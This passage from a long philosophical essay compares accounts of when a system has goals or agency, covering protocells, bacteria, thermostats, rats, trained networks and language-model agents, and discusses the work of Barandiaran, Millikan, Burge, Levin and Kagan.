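| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes |
| Bacterium whose metabolism guides its swimming | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### A protocell and a thermostat

Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, restates the conditions and shows how a norm could arise in a protocell, a simple precursor of a living cell. Its chemistry has three steps:

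A → B + W

B → C + M

C + F → 2A

F is food, W is waste, and M is the molecule that forms the membrane. Overall, each turn of the cycle converts one F into one W, one M and one extra A. Suppose the membrane loses 100 molecules of M a minute. To replace them, the cycle must turn at least 100 times a minute, which takes at least 100 molecules of food. If it runs more slowly than this for long, the membrane breaks down, the chemicals drift apart and the reactions stop. If food enters too fast, the protocell bursts. The protocell must therefore stay within a range that nobody chose. If the membrane adjusts the flow of food and waste to stay within that range, Barandiaran counts that as a minimal kind of action.

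He contrasts this with a rock, which lasts because of the bonds between its atoms, without having to do anything. A tornado maintains its own pattern for a while but can do nothing to survive when the weather changes. Robots are organised, but people design them and keep them going. In *Reconceiving representation-hungry cognition*, Kiverstein and Rietveld (2018) similarly argue that the goals of thermostats and computers come from design or programming.

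Barandiaran also mentions two other marks of agency, but a thermostat has both. One is that tiny signals can have huge effects. A whispered word carries about a billionth of a joule and can send millions of people to another country, while pushing them there would take at least a billion joules. A light touch on a thermostat's dial can likewise release a lot of heat. The other mark, which he takes from the philosopher Denis Walsh, is that the system varies its means to reach the same goal, which is much like plasticity. An integral thermostat does this too. So his account excludes the thermostat only because it doesn't maintain itself.

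Even the full 2009 definition may not exclude every thermostat. It requires a network of processes that depend on and enable one another, each of which would run down without the others. The network must also regulate its exchanges with the environment in a way that helps keep some of these processes going. A thermostat whose battery fails in the cold seems to meet the definition. The battery powers the switch, the switch runs the heater, the heater warms the room, and the warmth keeps the battery working. But it would be strange if this weakness in the battery were enough to give the thermostat a goal of its own.

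Defenders could require a system to make its own parts, which the thermostat does not do. But Barandiaran and colleagues deliberately allow for systems made of other processes, such as habits. They also suggest, in a footnote, that regulation must involve the whole system and not a separate controller with a fixed norm. This would exclude the thermostat, but it might exclude *E. coli* too.

### Swimming by metabolism

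The chemotaxis network of *E. coli* looks like a separate controller. Julius Adler showed in 1969 that the cells swim towards some chemicals they can't use and ignore some they can use, as Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo (2010) recount in *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis*. The network responds to whatever chemical binds to the receptors, regardless of what that chemical does for the cell. Barandiaran and colleagues leave open whether behaviour produced by such a reflex-like mechanism counts as agency.

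Egbert and colleagues modelled the opposite case, in which metabolism controls movement. Their simulated cell has no receptors. It contains a catalyst that decays over time and makes more of itself from an energy source and a raw material. The more catalyst there is, the more likely the cell is to tumble, so a well-fed cell tumbles almost constantly and stays where it is, while a hungry cell mostly runs and wanders until it finds food.

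Egbert and colleagues spread 100 of these cells evenly over a square, and the cells gathered around the food. When a second food was available everywhere, they no longer gathered there. In another experiment, the cells settled in two corners with different foods. The researchers then added a chemical that blocked the use of one food, and the cells left the corner with that food but stayed in the other. The cells also left areas containing a toxin they could not detect, because it slowed their metabolism, which made them tumble less and run more.

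A cell's past could also affect what attracted it. In one experiment, the cells needed an ingredient found only in a strip on one side of the square. Food on the other side attracted only cells that had already picked up the ingredient. A chemical's value to these cells therefore depends on what their metabolism can do with it at the time, as the third condition requires.

Some real bacteria behave similarly. If *Azospirillum brasilense* can no longer use a food, it loses its attraction to that food only. Even *E. coli* has some responses that depend on metabolism, including its attraction to oxygen. Fumarate, a product of its metabolism, acts directly on the flagellar motor and makes tumbling more likely. Egbert and colleagues suggest that fumarate might steer cells much as the catalyst does in their model, but they did not test this.

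The model shows that a metabolism can guide movement without a separate controller. It doesn't show how a cell separates itself from its surroundings, because the program supplies the membrane. Egbert and colleagues also chose the reaction constants by hand, and their cells use no energy to move. Egbert (2013), in *Bacterial Chemotaxis*, found that a basic form of steering by metabolism fails to prolong survival in some situations, and so does behaviour that responds only to the environment. A simple switch was enough to combine the two.

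### Purposes from a history of selection

The selection account can accommodate separate controllers. In *Functions* (1973), the philosopher Larry Wright proposed that a trait has the function of doing Z if it is there because it does Z, and Z results from its being there. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but animals have hearts because the pumping kept their ancestors alive, not because of the noise. On Wright's account, then, the function of hearts is to pump blood.

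Wright's formula is too broad. The philosopher Christopher Boorse imagined a hose that leaks gas and knocks out the scientist who would have repaired it. The leak persists because it knocks the scientist out, but that isn't its function. Ruth Millikan's version, in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), avoids this problem by requiring a history of copying. A trait's function is what earlier copies did that helps explain why copies exist now. The leak is not a copy of earlier leaks, so it has no function.

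On this account, a trait can have a function that it rarely performs. Very few sperm reach an egg, but the function of their tails is still to get them there. The account also explains how *E. coli* can make mistakes. If its receptors exist because they led earlier cells to food, then their function is to lead cells to food, and a cell that swims towards a useless chemical has made a mistake.

Something can have a function without having a goal. A heart, for example, is for pumping but doesn't pursue anything. Wright treated goals separately, as a feature of behaviour. On his account, behaviour has a goal if it tends to bring about some result and occurs because it tends to bring about that result. This resembles the criterion in the previous section, except that the "because" may refer to past selection. An animal can then have a goal even if it wouldn't change its behaviour when its actions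 stopped working, so Hershberger's chicks could be pursuing food even as they chased it away.

### Chess, spawning and suicide

Chess is a problem for the self-maintenance account because winning a game does nothing for most players' survival. Barandiaran and colleagues reply that living things can maintain more than their metabolism, including their habits. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, describe a person as a mesh of habits that sustains its identity by acting. A philosopher, for example, wants to write a good paper partly because being a philosopher is part of who they are. The same may be true of a keen chess player. This explanation is less convincing for someone who plays one game to pass the time on a train and never intends to play again, but still wants to win.

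Suicide is a harder case, because it ends a person's habits as well as their metabolism. Barandiaran and colleagues allow actions that respond to a tension instead of an immediate threat, but they add that such actions avert more direct threats, which suicide does not. A person can nonetheless intend and plan it. The self-maintenance account could accommodate this by explaining only which systems can have goals, not what those goals are. This narrower claim seems sensible, but it means that knowing how a system maintains itself may not tell us what it will try to do.

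Many Pacific salmon swim upriver, spawn and die. Selection explains this easily, since the salmon exist because their ancestors did the same. On the self-maintenance account, the system that maintains itself would have to be something larger than the fish, such as its lineage.

Chess is also a problem for the selection view, because the game is too recent to have shaped how human brains evolved. Millikan answers that a mechanism can give functions to entirely new things. Her example is a chameleon, whose colouring mechanism is for matching its background. If it sits on something no chameleon has sat on before, its new colour is for matching that. Similarly, people form desires because acting on desires generally helped their ancestors, and each desire is for bringing about its own fulfilment, even if it is new or harms the person who has it. This accounts for both chess and suicide, but only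 if we can say what makes an inner state a desire for one thing rather than another.

### Swampman

In *Knowing One's Own Mind* (1987), the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a swamp and, by chance, creates an exact physical copy of him. This Swampman behaves just as Davidson would. But he has no ancestors and has never learned anything, so on Millikan's account pumping blood is not his heart's function and he has no desires. She accepts this conclusion. On the self-maintenance account, he has goals from the first moment, because he breathes, digests and repairs himself.

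Defenders of the selection view can reply that a theory of real organisms doesn't have to fit imaginary ones. That is a fair defence in biology, where hearts always have a history of selection, but it is weaker if we want to predict what a system will do next. If Swampman's body is short of food, the best prediction is that he will go to the fridge, even though he has no such history.

### Trained networks

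Barandiaran and Almendros apply the three conditions to language models and conclude that the models are not autonomous agents. A model doesn't produce or maintain itself, and people supply the measure of error that its training reduces. It partly meets the condition of being a source of activity, because it reads its own output and developers can give it memory and tools. Their observation that ChatGPT never realises its mistakes unless prompted is out of date, since coding agents now run tests and repair their own errors. This doesn't affect the other two conditions.

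These conditions don't exclude machines in principle. Barandiaran and colleagues state that life is sufficient for agency, but that agency is "not restricted to living organisms". A machine would need some feedback between what it does and whether it keeps running. Suppose an AI agent earned money online to pay for its server, and would stop running if it stopped earning. This resembles the thermostat with the poor battery, so whether it counts as an agent depends on whether a system has to make its own parts.

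Trained networks meet the selection account more easily, because training keeps behavior that earned reward. By Wright's formula, if a network heads for green doors because doing so earned reward, reaching them is a goal of the network, even after its weights are frozen. Millikan's version fits less well, because training adjusts one set of weights rather than copying the most successful of many. Still, defenders of the selection account often count trial-and-error learning in animals as selection, and training by reward is quite similar.

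But the goal that the selection account identifies may not be the one that guides the network. In the corridor example, the network was rewarded for reaching the green door, so its behaviour was selected for doing that. If the network heads for the ends of corridors, then on the selection account, passing a door halfway along counts as a failure to achieve its goal. This matches the developers' view of what went wrong, but it would not have helped them predict it. With language models, Wright's formula also gives no way to decide whether the early training on text or the later training by reward is the history that counts.

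## The view that goals begin with sensing, memory or representation

Millikan's answer to the chess problem assumes that people have desires for specific things. A history of selection doesn't show which systems have such states. Some biologists and philosophers therefore ask which capacity a system needs before it can pursue anything. The main candidates are memory, representation, and sensing joined to movement.

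Most of this argument is about minimal cognition, the simplest kind of process that counts as cognitive. Cognition differs from having goals, since a person can recognise a face without pursuing anything. But the debates about where cognition and goals begin involve much the same capacities, because a system can hardly pursue food unless something in it registers food or something that usually accompanies it.

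### Swimming and digesting

The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela held that all living things are cognitive, because every organism maintains itself by responding appropriately to its surroundings. Van Duijn, Keijzer and Franken (2006) object in *Principles of Minimal Cognition* that this makes it hard to tell a rabbit's cognition from a carrot's. They also reject a proposal by Alvaro Moreno and colleagues that cognition requires a nervous system. Moreno and colleagues argued that nerves connect sensing to movement quickly, without interference from the slower chemistry of metabolism. If that is what nerves contribute, anything else that does the same job should count too, and the chemotaxis network of *E. coli* does something very similar.

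On their own account, cognition begins when an organism coordinates sensing and movement on top of a working metabolism. They contrast two things *E. coli* does. When its usual food, glucose, runs low and lactose is plentiful, the cell switches on a cluster of genes called the lac operon and starts to digest lactose. This changes the cell's own chemical reactions, so it is still part of metabolism. In chemotaxis, the cell swims to a richer spot, which improves the conditions for digestion but isn't itself a step in digestion.

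The lac operon also responds to the cell's surroundings and gets the cell fed, so the difference between the two cases must lie in the movement. Van Duijn and colleagues defend using movement as the criterion by pointing to evolution, since larger animals have greatly elaborated the coordination of sensing and movement. This is a reasonable argument about the origins of cognition. It is less convincing about goals, because a cell that switches to lactose when glucose runs out reaches the same end by another route, which Nagel's tradition called plasticity.

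*Minimal Model Explanations of Cognition* describes active materials, which are not alive but propel themselves and, in some circumstances, follow gradients and avoid obstacles. Its definition excludes them only because they lack a metabolism, so it requires self-maintenance as well as sensing and movement.

The requirement of sensing is also questionable. *Is Empiricism Empirically False?* (Miłkowski, 2017) discusses the theory that nervous systems first evolved to coordinate contractions across sheets of tissue. Researchers modelled a tube-shaped animal made of excitable cells that signal to their neighbours, and it produced coordinated patterns of activity without sensory input. Miłkowski concludes that minimal cognition requires action but not senses. If he is right, cognition can exist without the kind of goals that feedback explains, because an animal that gets no input from its surroundings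 cannot correct its course towards anything in them.

### Memory and decisions in bacteria

Lyon (2015), in *The cognitive cell*, doubts that anyone can separate metabolism from cognition, even in people, because the immune system plays a part in normal memory and learning. She defines cognition by its function, which is to help an organism get to know, value and interact with its environment so that it can survive, grow and reproduce. Well-studied bacteria have at least eight capacities that serve this purpose: sensing, valence (assigning a value to present circumstances), behaviour, memory, learning, anticipation, combining signals, and communication.

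Lyon compares cognition with breathing. Biologists began with human breath and followed the evidence to a chemical process that people share with organisms without lungs. But scientists who study memory still measure other species against humans. Lyon distinguishes a broad, biological sense of each cognitive capacity from a narrow, human one, as in these four examples.

| Capacity | Broad sense | Narrow sense |
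|---|---|---|
| Memory | Keeping information for any length of time | Keeping information that no longer depends on an immediate stimulus |
| Learning | Changing behaviour through experience | Conditioning, or changing the rules that govern behaviour |
| Anticipation | Changing behaviour because one event usually follows another | Expecting or planning, potentially in a way explicit to the agent |
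| Motivation | Having implicit goals that arise from the conditions of existence | Having goals that are explicit to the agent |

By this table, *E. coli* has goals in the broad sense but not in the narrow one. Memory in the broad sense is far too inclusive a criterion on its own, however, because a footprint in mud keeps information for a while and an integral thermostat keeps a record of past error. Lyon can exclude both because neither uses its record to stay alive, but the criterion then depends largely on survival.

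Evidence for learning in single cells is stronger than this might suggest. *On the prospects of basal cognition research becoming fully evolutionary* (Fábregas-Tejeda and Sims, 2025) cites experiments in which the single-celled pond organism *Stentor* and the slime mould *Physarum* showed habituation, a simple form of learning in which the response to a repeated stimulus fades. Neither organism has neurons. Sceptics reply that nobody has shown beyond doubt that this resembles what cognitive scientists call learning.

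Bechtel and Bich attribute decisions to control mechanisms, which determine when and how an organism's production mechanisms run. Production mechanisms build, repair or move the organism. A control mechanism makes a decision when it measures something, applies a norm to the measurement and selects what happens next. Their simplest example is a single enzyme with two binding sites. When a molecule attaches to one site, the enzyme changes shape, which alters how fast it drives a reaction at the other. The enzyme's structure, which the organism built, embodies the norm without representing it.

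Bechtel and Bich describe repressor proteins in the same way. A repressor blocks a gene until the right molecule binds to the repressor. The lac operon, which van Duijn and colleagues use as their example of mere metabolism, has a repressor of this kind, so Bechtel and Bich would find a decision there, and therefore cognition. The two groups disagree about what counts as cognition, not about the chemistry. Fred Keijzer, one of van Duijn's co-authors, has objected that a cognitive organism must act in the world, not just make decisions. Bechtel and Bich answer that an activity is cognitive because of what the agent contributes by selecting it.

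Keijzer's objection is strong on the question of goals. The enzyme's structure determines how it responds to a molecule, but doesn't specify an outcome that the response has to reach. An enzyme that always responds to the same molecule in the same way is a reactive system. If there is a goal here, it belongs to the whole cell, whose survival depends on many such responses.

### Acting without representing

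The philosopher Tyler Burge also attributes action to the whole organism. In *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), he credits single cells with what he calls primitive agency, which does not require beliefs, desires or any other representation. Pollon (2019) examines the account in detail in *Agency in the Natural World*. Burge defines an action as coordinated behaviour that comes from the organism's central capacities and not purely from a subsystem. A paramecium, a single-celled organism, acts when it turns its body so that its gullet faces food and then eats, but not when proteins pass through its membrane. A deer that freezes in headlights is behaving but not acting, because freezing shuts down its central capacities.

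Pollon argues that Burge never explains what "central" means in a cell. In larger animals, it roughly means under the control of the central nervous system. The closest equivalent in a paramecium is the nucleus, but the nucleus helps to regulate almost everything the cell does, so all the cell's behaviour would count as action. Switching genes on and off is arguably too slow to steer a swimming cell from moment to moment, but ruling out the nucleus for that reason would leave no other candidate, and *E. coli* doesn't have a nucleus. Bechtel and Bich find that organisms typically have several control mechanisms with none in overall charge, which adds to the difficulty. Pollon concludes that no biological finding could refute Burge's account and that the account is therefore trivial.

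Pollon's own proposal is easier to test. On this view, basic agency is movement towards the best overall place to be, when several features of the environment matter to the organism and often compete. His examples are a single-celled alga and a water flea. *E. coli* would probably qualify, because its receptors respond to amino acids, sugars and oxygen, and these responses all influence the same few flagella. A thermostat would not qualify, because it doesn't move.

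Burge draws a second line above primitive agency, at perception. According to the *Critical notice of Origins of Objectivity, by Tyler Burge* (2012), he holds that a representation by its nature can be correct or incorrect, so a state that merely varies with something in the world, even reliably and usefully, is not a representation. Schwarz's *Review of Tyler Burge* says that in perception an organism attributes properties to objects around it, which does not require language. Burge's main evidence for perception is constancy, as when an animal sees an approaching object as staying the same size even though its image on the retina grows. Nothing comparable seems to happen when a chemical binds to a bacterium's receptors.

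On Burge's view, a paramecium that turns the wrong way has failed to eat but has not made a mistake about where the food is. He can therefore say that simple organisms act towards ends without having to show that they represent those ends. Primitive agency is not enough to explain Scheffler's cat, which is waiting for something that isn't there, but Burge can credit the cat with more because it perceives.

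### Reasons and garage doors

The philosopher Fred Adams denies that bacteria are cognitive. In *The Mark of the Cognitive*, Adams and Garrison tie cognition to actions that we explain by the agent's reasons. Adams also requires representations with a property called intensionality, meaning that they present a thing in one way and not another. For example, someone can want to meet their favourite novelist without wanting to meet the man next door, even if the two are the same person. A cell that swims towards aspartate seems to have nothing like this.

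He also argues that plants and bacteria respond to the here and now in a hardwired, inflexible way, as Segundo-Ortin and Calvo report in *Are plants cognitive?* He has compared plants to garage doors, according to Ortin in *The Philosophy Of Plant Cognition*. *E. coli* has a short memory, so the claim about the here and now is false of it, but the claim about hardwiring is harder to dismiss because Brown and Berg's cells lengthened their runs although they gained nothing by it.

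Segundo-Ortin and Calvo reply that plants behave like animals in many ways. This counts against the charge that plants are inflexible, but it doesn't show that they have reasons. So high a standard also does little to distinguish among the organisms that fall below it. Van Duijn and colleagues complain that human-centred definitions group nematode worms, octopuses, sharks and squirrel monkeys together as non-cognitive, and treat all their behaviour as reflex or instinct. If having a goal required reasons of Adams's kind, we would still need another word for what an octopus has that a garage door doesn't.

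### The magnetic bacterium

The dispute over representation affects which goal we ascribe to a system, as well as whether we ascribe one at all. The standard example is bacteria that contain chains of magnetic crystals. Kirschvink explains in *South-Seeking Magnetic Bacteria* that the crystals passively align the cell with the Earth's magnetic field, like a compass needle. The bacteria live at the boundary between mud and water, where oxygen is scarce. If something stirs up the mud and exposes them to oxygen, those from the northern hemisphere swim rapidly towards magnetic north.

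They go down as a result, because the field slopes downwards to the north in that hemisphere. If we treat the Earth as a simple bar magnet, the slope follows from the magnetic latitude:

tan(slope) = 2 × tan(latitude).

At 45 degrees north, the field slopes down at about 63 degrees, so a cell that swims 10 centimetres along it descends about 9. Bacteria in the southern hemisphere generally swim south, which also takes them down. According to *Anomalous Magnetic Orientations of Magnetosome Chains in a Magnetotactic Bacterium*, following the field lets them search for the right oxygen level along a single line instead of in three dimensions.

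The philosopher Fred Dretske made these bacteria famous in the 1980s by asking what happens when someone moves a northern one to the southern hemisphere. At 45 degrees south, the same 10-centimetre swim takes it 9 centimetres up, into water with harmful amounts of oxygen. The crystals are now wrong if they represent the direction of low oxygen, but still accurate if they represent magnetic north, in which case the cell is harmed only because following north no longer takes it down.

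The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes a family of theories in which what a state represents depends on biological functions. On these theories, what the bacteria represent would depend on what their crystals are for. PhilPapers' *Teleological accounts of mental content* gives the main objection, which is that functions are not determinate enough to settle what a state represents. In the northern hemisphere, the bacteria's ancestors that headed for magnetic north also headed for less oxygen. Selection favoured them for doing both, much as training rewarded the corridor network both for reaching green doors and for reaching the ends of corridors.

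Millikan decides what the signal is about by looking at the parts of the system that use it. Swimming in the indicated direction helps the cell only if there is less oxygen that way, so the signal is about oxygen and the transplanted cell is wrong. Other philosophers look at what the detector responds to, the magnetic field, and conclude that the cell is right. Dretske thought such a simple system could not misrepresent oxygen. To do so, it would need several ways of detecting the same thing and the ability to learn new ones, so that no single signal could take the place of the thing itself. Burge would find no representation here. The passive alignment supports him, since a field can turn a magnet without the magnet representing the field.

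If the cell's goal is low oxygen, it is failing in the southern hemisphere, and we might expect it to change course if it could detect the failure. If its goal is to go north, it is succeeding and has nothing to correct. *Magnetic Misfits* (2006), from the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution, reports that in the laboratory, northern bacteria swim north in response to high oxygen. So oxygen affects whether they make the trip, and the magnetic field determines the direction. In the southern hemisphere, this would make things worse, as happened with Hershberger's chicks. Swimming north would bring the cell into more oxygen, which would keep it swimming north.

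Low oxygen is thus the better candidate for the goal, with swimming north as a means that the cell cannot change. But the rule "swim north when oxygen is high" predicts the same behaviour without assuming a goal. The usual story also doesn't fit every species. The Woods Hole account describes a barbell-shaped bacterium from New England that responds to high oxygen by swimming south, even though following the field in that direction should take it up.

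### Levin's scale of goals

The biologist Michael Levin, who developed the *Mind Everywhere* framework, proposes replacing the search for a threshold with a scale that ranks systems by the size, in space and time, of the largest goals they can pursue. He calls this range a cognitive light cone. A bacterium deals with nearby chemicals over a short time. A dog's goals can cover a larger area and a longer period, and a person can work for something on the other side of the world that will happen after their death. The scale also applies to parts of organisms and to groups. A salamander's cells, for instance, can together rebuild a lost leg and stop when it is complete, a goal far larger than any single cell.

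The scale can compare very different systems, but only if their goals are already known. The magnetic bacterium's goal is perhaps a few centimetres away if it is to reach the mud, but thousands of kilometres away if it is magnetic north, which would put the bacterium above the dog in spatial reach. The length of a system's memory is also an unreliable guide to the size of its goal. The integral thermostat adds up errors over hours, while *E. coli* compares only the last few seconds.

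Fábregas-Tejeda and Sims report a criticism by the philosopher Carrie Figdor that also applies to Levin's scale. She accepts that scientists can use the same mathematical models, such as feedback control, for organisms with and without neurons. But she objects that the models leave out how the behaviour of the simple organisms is related, by descent or in concept, to that of animals we already regard as cognitive. Two systems could then have the same place on the scale for unrelated reasons. Levin can reply that he wants the description that best helps people predict and influence a system. This reply brings him close to Dennett, but it also means that sharing a place on the scale is not evidence of shared ancestry or mechanism.

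Farnsworth (2018), in *How Organisms Gained Causal Independence and How It Might Be Quantified*, ranks organisms by how many goal-directed control loops they have nested inside one another. The five steps, in ascending order, are keeping internal conditions stable, linking perception to action, choosing among actions, cognition, and a memory that supports modelling the self and evaluating possible actions in advance. Because the ranking depends on how an organism's control is organised, biologists can use it without estimating how far away the organism's goal is, but they have to agree on where one loop ends and another begins.

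### How widely cognition extends

Fábregas-Tejeda and Sims are sympathetic to research on cognition in simple organisms, but they warn against assuming that all life is cognitive. If it is, cognition began with life, and everything that evolved later is an elaboration of it. Researchers then can't use the word "cognitive" to ask when a capacity appeared, or why one lineage has it and another doesn't. Fábregas-Tejeda and Sims are equally critical of assuming that only animals with neurons can be cognitive, an assumption that would have discouraged the experiments on *Stentor* and slime moulds.

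They recommend treating how far cognition extends as an open empirical question, and studying differences as well as similarities. Bacteria in a biofilm, a colony held together on a surface, signal to each other through potassium channels, as neurons in a brain do, and in both cases the signalling contributes to memory. Calling both "cognitive" doesn't explain why the two kinds of memory work so differently. Their advice is good for biologists, but biologists can't choose a definition of cognition by experiment alone. Biologists understand the lac operon well, for example, but people still disagree about whether it makes decisions.

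In *Early transitions in the evolution of cognition*, Nejad Kourki (2025) accepts the warning and mostly avoids the word "cognition". He instead tracks coordination, which he defines as an organism's capacity to regulate its own behaviour and that of its parts in response to internal and external signals. He describes three stages in early animals. At first, unspecialised cells coordinated with one another through widely distributed signals. Later, some cells, such as neurons, specialised in coordination, and eventually these cells formed tissues and organs. He suggests that researchers who want to keep the word "cognition" could limit it to fairly rapid, reversible coordination through chemical or electrical signals, which would separate it from slower changes such as growth.

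Biologists can study coordination in this sense without first agreeing about representation. Such studies show which parts of an animal regulate which others, and through what channels, but not what the animal is pursuing.

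## Whether the views mark one line, several or none

If the five views differed only in how strict they are, their thresholds would lie on a single scale, and any system that met a strict view's criteria would also meet those of the more lenient views. The table applies each view to the same six systems. Some verdicts extend a view to a system that its defenders did not discuss, as with the feedback view's verdicts on the rat and the game-playing network.

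| System | Feedback towards an end state | Goals best predict it | Acts because of what its actions bring about | Maintains itself, or has a history of selection | Senses, remembers or represents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marble in a bowl | Only if returning to the bottom is enough | No | No | No | No |
| Thermostat | Yes | Borderline | No, though its designers did | No | No, on most versions |
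| Chemotactic bacterium | Yes | Probably not, as a short rule does as well | Not a single cell | Yes | Senses and moves, but probably doesn't represent |
| Rat pressing a lever from habit | Yes for pressing, unclear for food | No, as "press if there is a lever" does better | No, unless it has time to relearn | Yes | Yes |
| Frozen game-playing network | Arguably, during a game | Yes | Not without its training process | Selection probably, self-maintenance no | Depends on what its activations represent |
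| Language model working as an agent | Yes | Yes | Depends on what counts as its rule | Selection probably, self-maintenance no | Remembers, but representation is disputed |

### Where the verdicts diverge

The views do not mark one line, because some of them classify the same systems in opposite ways. On the prediction view, the network and the language model have goals, while the bacterium and the rat's habitual pressing probably don't. On the self-maintenance view, it is the other way round. Neither view can be a stricter version of the other, because none of these cases has goals on both.

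The views depend on different facts. A thermostat holds an outcome steady, but it would not change its rule if heating began to cool the room, and it loses nothing if the room stays cold. A bacterium's rule is just as fixed, but the bacterium dies if it finds no food. A hungry rat that has only recently learned to press a lever resists disturbances, adapts when pressing stops working, and needs the food. These properties usually occur together in familiar animals, which may be why people don't separate them in everyday talk about goals.

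The rat's row mixes verdicts on the whole animal with verdicts on one thing it does. The rat perceives its surroundings and keeps itself alive whatever it is doing, but the tests based on prediction and consequences apply only to its pressing. The language model's row depends on whether its record of what it has tried counts as part of its input or part of its rule. Its weights stay fixed during a task, but the record keeps growing, and the model can switch methods when one fails. The model follows one fixed rule throughout if the record is input, but adapts if the record is part of the rule.

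### Words or behaviour

Supporters of the feedback and self-maintenance views predict the same behaviour from a thermostat. Both expect it to turn on the heater when someone opens a window, and neither expects it to do anything to avoid being scrapped. They disagree about how to use the word "goal". The dispute over the rat is about behaviour, because the two sides expect different results from a devaluation test.

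The game-playing network can produce either kind of disagreement. Suppose the organisers of a Go tournament announce that the player with less territory now wins. Someone who predicts the network's moves by assuming it wants to win will expect it to start giving territory away. But if the board is its only input, it will play as before. A supporter of the prediction view can say instead that it wants territory, but then both sides expect the same moves and disagree only about whether "wants" is the right word.

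*A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance* (Hallgren, 2026) compares how six fields model agents. It marks goal-directedness as necessary in all six and memory as necessary in only four. But the fields mean different things by a "goal", such as fitness in evolutionary theory and a setpoint in control engineering.

One of his examples is the slime mould *Physarum*, which finds the shortest route through a maze to food and takes the second-best route if someone cuts the first. A developmental biologist sees an organism pursuing a goal, while a cognitive scientist would probably deny that it has one. A control theorist might model the density ρ of living material in each tube as

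rate of change of ρ = α(ρ* − ρ) + β × (sum of differences from neighbouring tubes),

where ρ* is a setpoint related to nutrients, and α and β are constants. Nothing in this equation favours short routes unless the setpoints already do. With fixed setpoints it also has only one resting state, so a mould that obeyed it would not learn from one maze to the next. The biologist expects it to adapt to new challenges in ways that simple feedback cannot explain. Hallgren concludes that each model is useful for its own purpose and none is simply wrong. Where two of them predict different results for the same experiment, however, at least one is wrong about that experiment. The evidence that *Physarum* habituates counts against the equation, at least in this simple form.

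### A threshold

*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (Kagan, Earp and colleagues, 2025) proposes a single line that every agent must cross, although crossing it doesn't make something an agent. The paper sorts systems by how they turn inputs into outputs.

- Class I systems have no memory: output = gain × input + noise.
- Class II systems can have memory but follow a fixed rule T: output = T(input) + noise.
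- Class III systems change the rule as they go: output = Tₜ(input) + noise, where the next rule, Tₜ₊₁, depends on the present rule and output.

Only Class III systems can be agents. Kagan and colleagues illustrate the classes with simulations of a thermostat, a memristor (an electrical component whose resistance depends on past current or voltage) and an adaptive memristor, which adjusts its own sensitivity. They feed each device an oscillating input and plot its output against that input. The thermostat's points fall on fixed lines. The memristor traces a loop, because its output also depends on earlier inputs, and it retraces this loop on every cycle. The adaptive memristor's loop gradually shifts. Its output also lags increasingly behind its input, while the ordinary memristor's lag stays constant and the thermostat has none.

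The thermostat is meant to be a clear case of Class I, but Kagan and colleagues list on/off thermostats under Class I and "bang-bang" thermostats, another name for the same device, under Class II. Their simulation doesn't settle which class it belongs to, because a clock switches the simulated thermostat between two gains regardless of its input, which makes it more like a heater on a timer.

A household thermostat belongs in Class II by the classification's own test for memory. Its heater switches on and off at slightly different temperatures, so at 20 degrees it may be on or off, depending on which limit the room reached last. A plot of heating against temperature therefore forms a loop. A marble has this kind of memory too, since its position depends on earlier pushes. If the thermostat stayed in Class I, it would rank below the marble.

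An integral thermostat may even reach Class III. The adaptive memristor gets there partly by shifting its baseline, b, according to

rate of change of b = γ × (target − recent average of its internal state),

where γ is a constant. This is integral control, because b adds up past errors just as the thermostat's accumulated term, S, does. S also changes how much heat the thermostat supplies at a given temperature. If a shifting baseline counts as a changing rule in one device, it should count in the other.

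One can avoid this by calling S a memory inside a fixed rule, but the same move works for the memristor and any other Class III system, because the procedure for updating the rule doesn't itself change. Kagan and colleagues could say that slow changes alter the rule and fast ones are memory, but someone would have to choose the cutoff. They measure something real and useful, since a device whose responses drift needs different testing from one whose responses don't. It is less clear that they have found a natural boundary for agency.

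### One scale or several

Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, treat goal-directedness as a matter of degree. They rate a system on how it chooses actions, what it models about their results, and how it adapts when those results change.

| System | Choosing actions | Modelling results | Adapting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Reacts to the present reading | None | None |
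| Language model | Keeps track of context | Correlations | Uses context |
| Autonomous car | Keeps track of its state | Effects of its own actions | Uses context |
| Robotic gripper | Keeps track of its state | Effects of its own actions | Updates its parameters |
| Human | Uses flexible knowledge and beliefs | What would have happened otherwise | Reflects and changes strategy |

Miehling and colleagues describe agency as a spectrum but exclude the thermostat, because a system must adapt at least a little to be on the spectrum. Above that minimum, their ratings happen to form a single order, since each system in the table rates at least as high on every scale as those listed before it. A gripper ranks higher than a language model in this order. The language model's low rating for modelling the results of its actions fits a model that answers one prompt, but it fits less well a coding agent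 that runs tests to find out what its actions do.

The order also depends on which scales one includes. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) uses autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. A language model does better than a gripper on generality but not on every scale, so neither is simply more of an agent than the other. The paper therefore gives each system a profile instead of a total. A profile is more informative for deciding what oversight a system needs, because a narrow system that acts without supervision raises different problems from a general one that only answers questions.

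Agency can have a threshold and still be a matter of degree above it. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) takes this view, requiring every agent to have at least some perception, intent, constraint, feedback and capacity to weigh what matters at the moment. The capacity to weigh what matters is separate from feedback, which can explain how a system reaches a target but not how it chooses among several. Unlike a thermostat with one setpoint, the personal assistant in Ferreira's example has to choose. It receives an urgent work warning, a burst of family messages and a health alert within a few minutes, and must decide which of them justifies an interruption.

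### Does agency depend on a frame of reference?

It is hard to separate a memory from a rule, which suggests that every verdict depends partly on the observer. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that this is true of agency in general. In their definition, adapted from Barandiaran and colleagues, an agent has a boundary, is the source of its actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue it. They argue that applying any of these conditions requires first making a choice.

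- The boundary of a person holding a stick may or may not include the stick, depending on what the person is doing with it.
- Whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which variables go into the causal model, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge.
- Any behaviour fits some goal. A rock might want to roll downhill, or to convince everyone that it is a rock. A reward function that gives every outcome zero fits all behaviour, because it makes every action equally good.
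- A policy that always gives the same response to the same input is adaptive if any change in output counts, and fixed if only a change in the policy counts.

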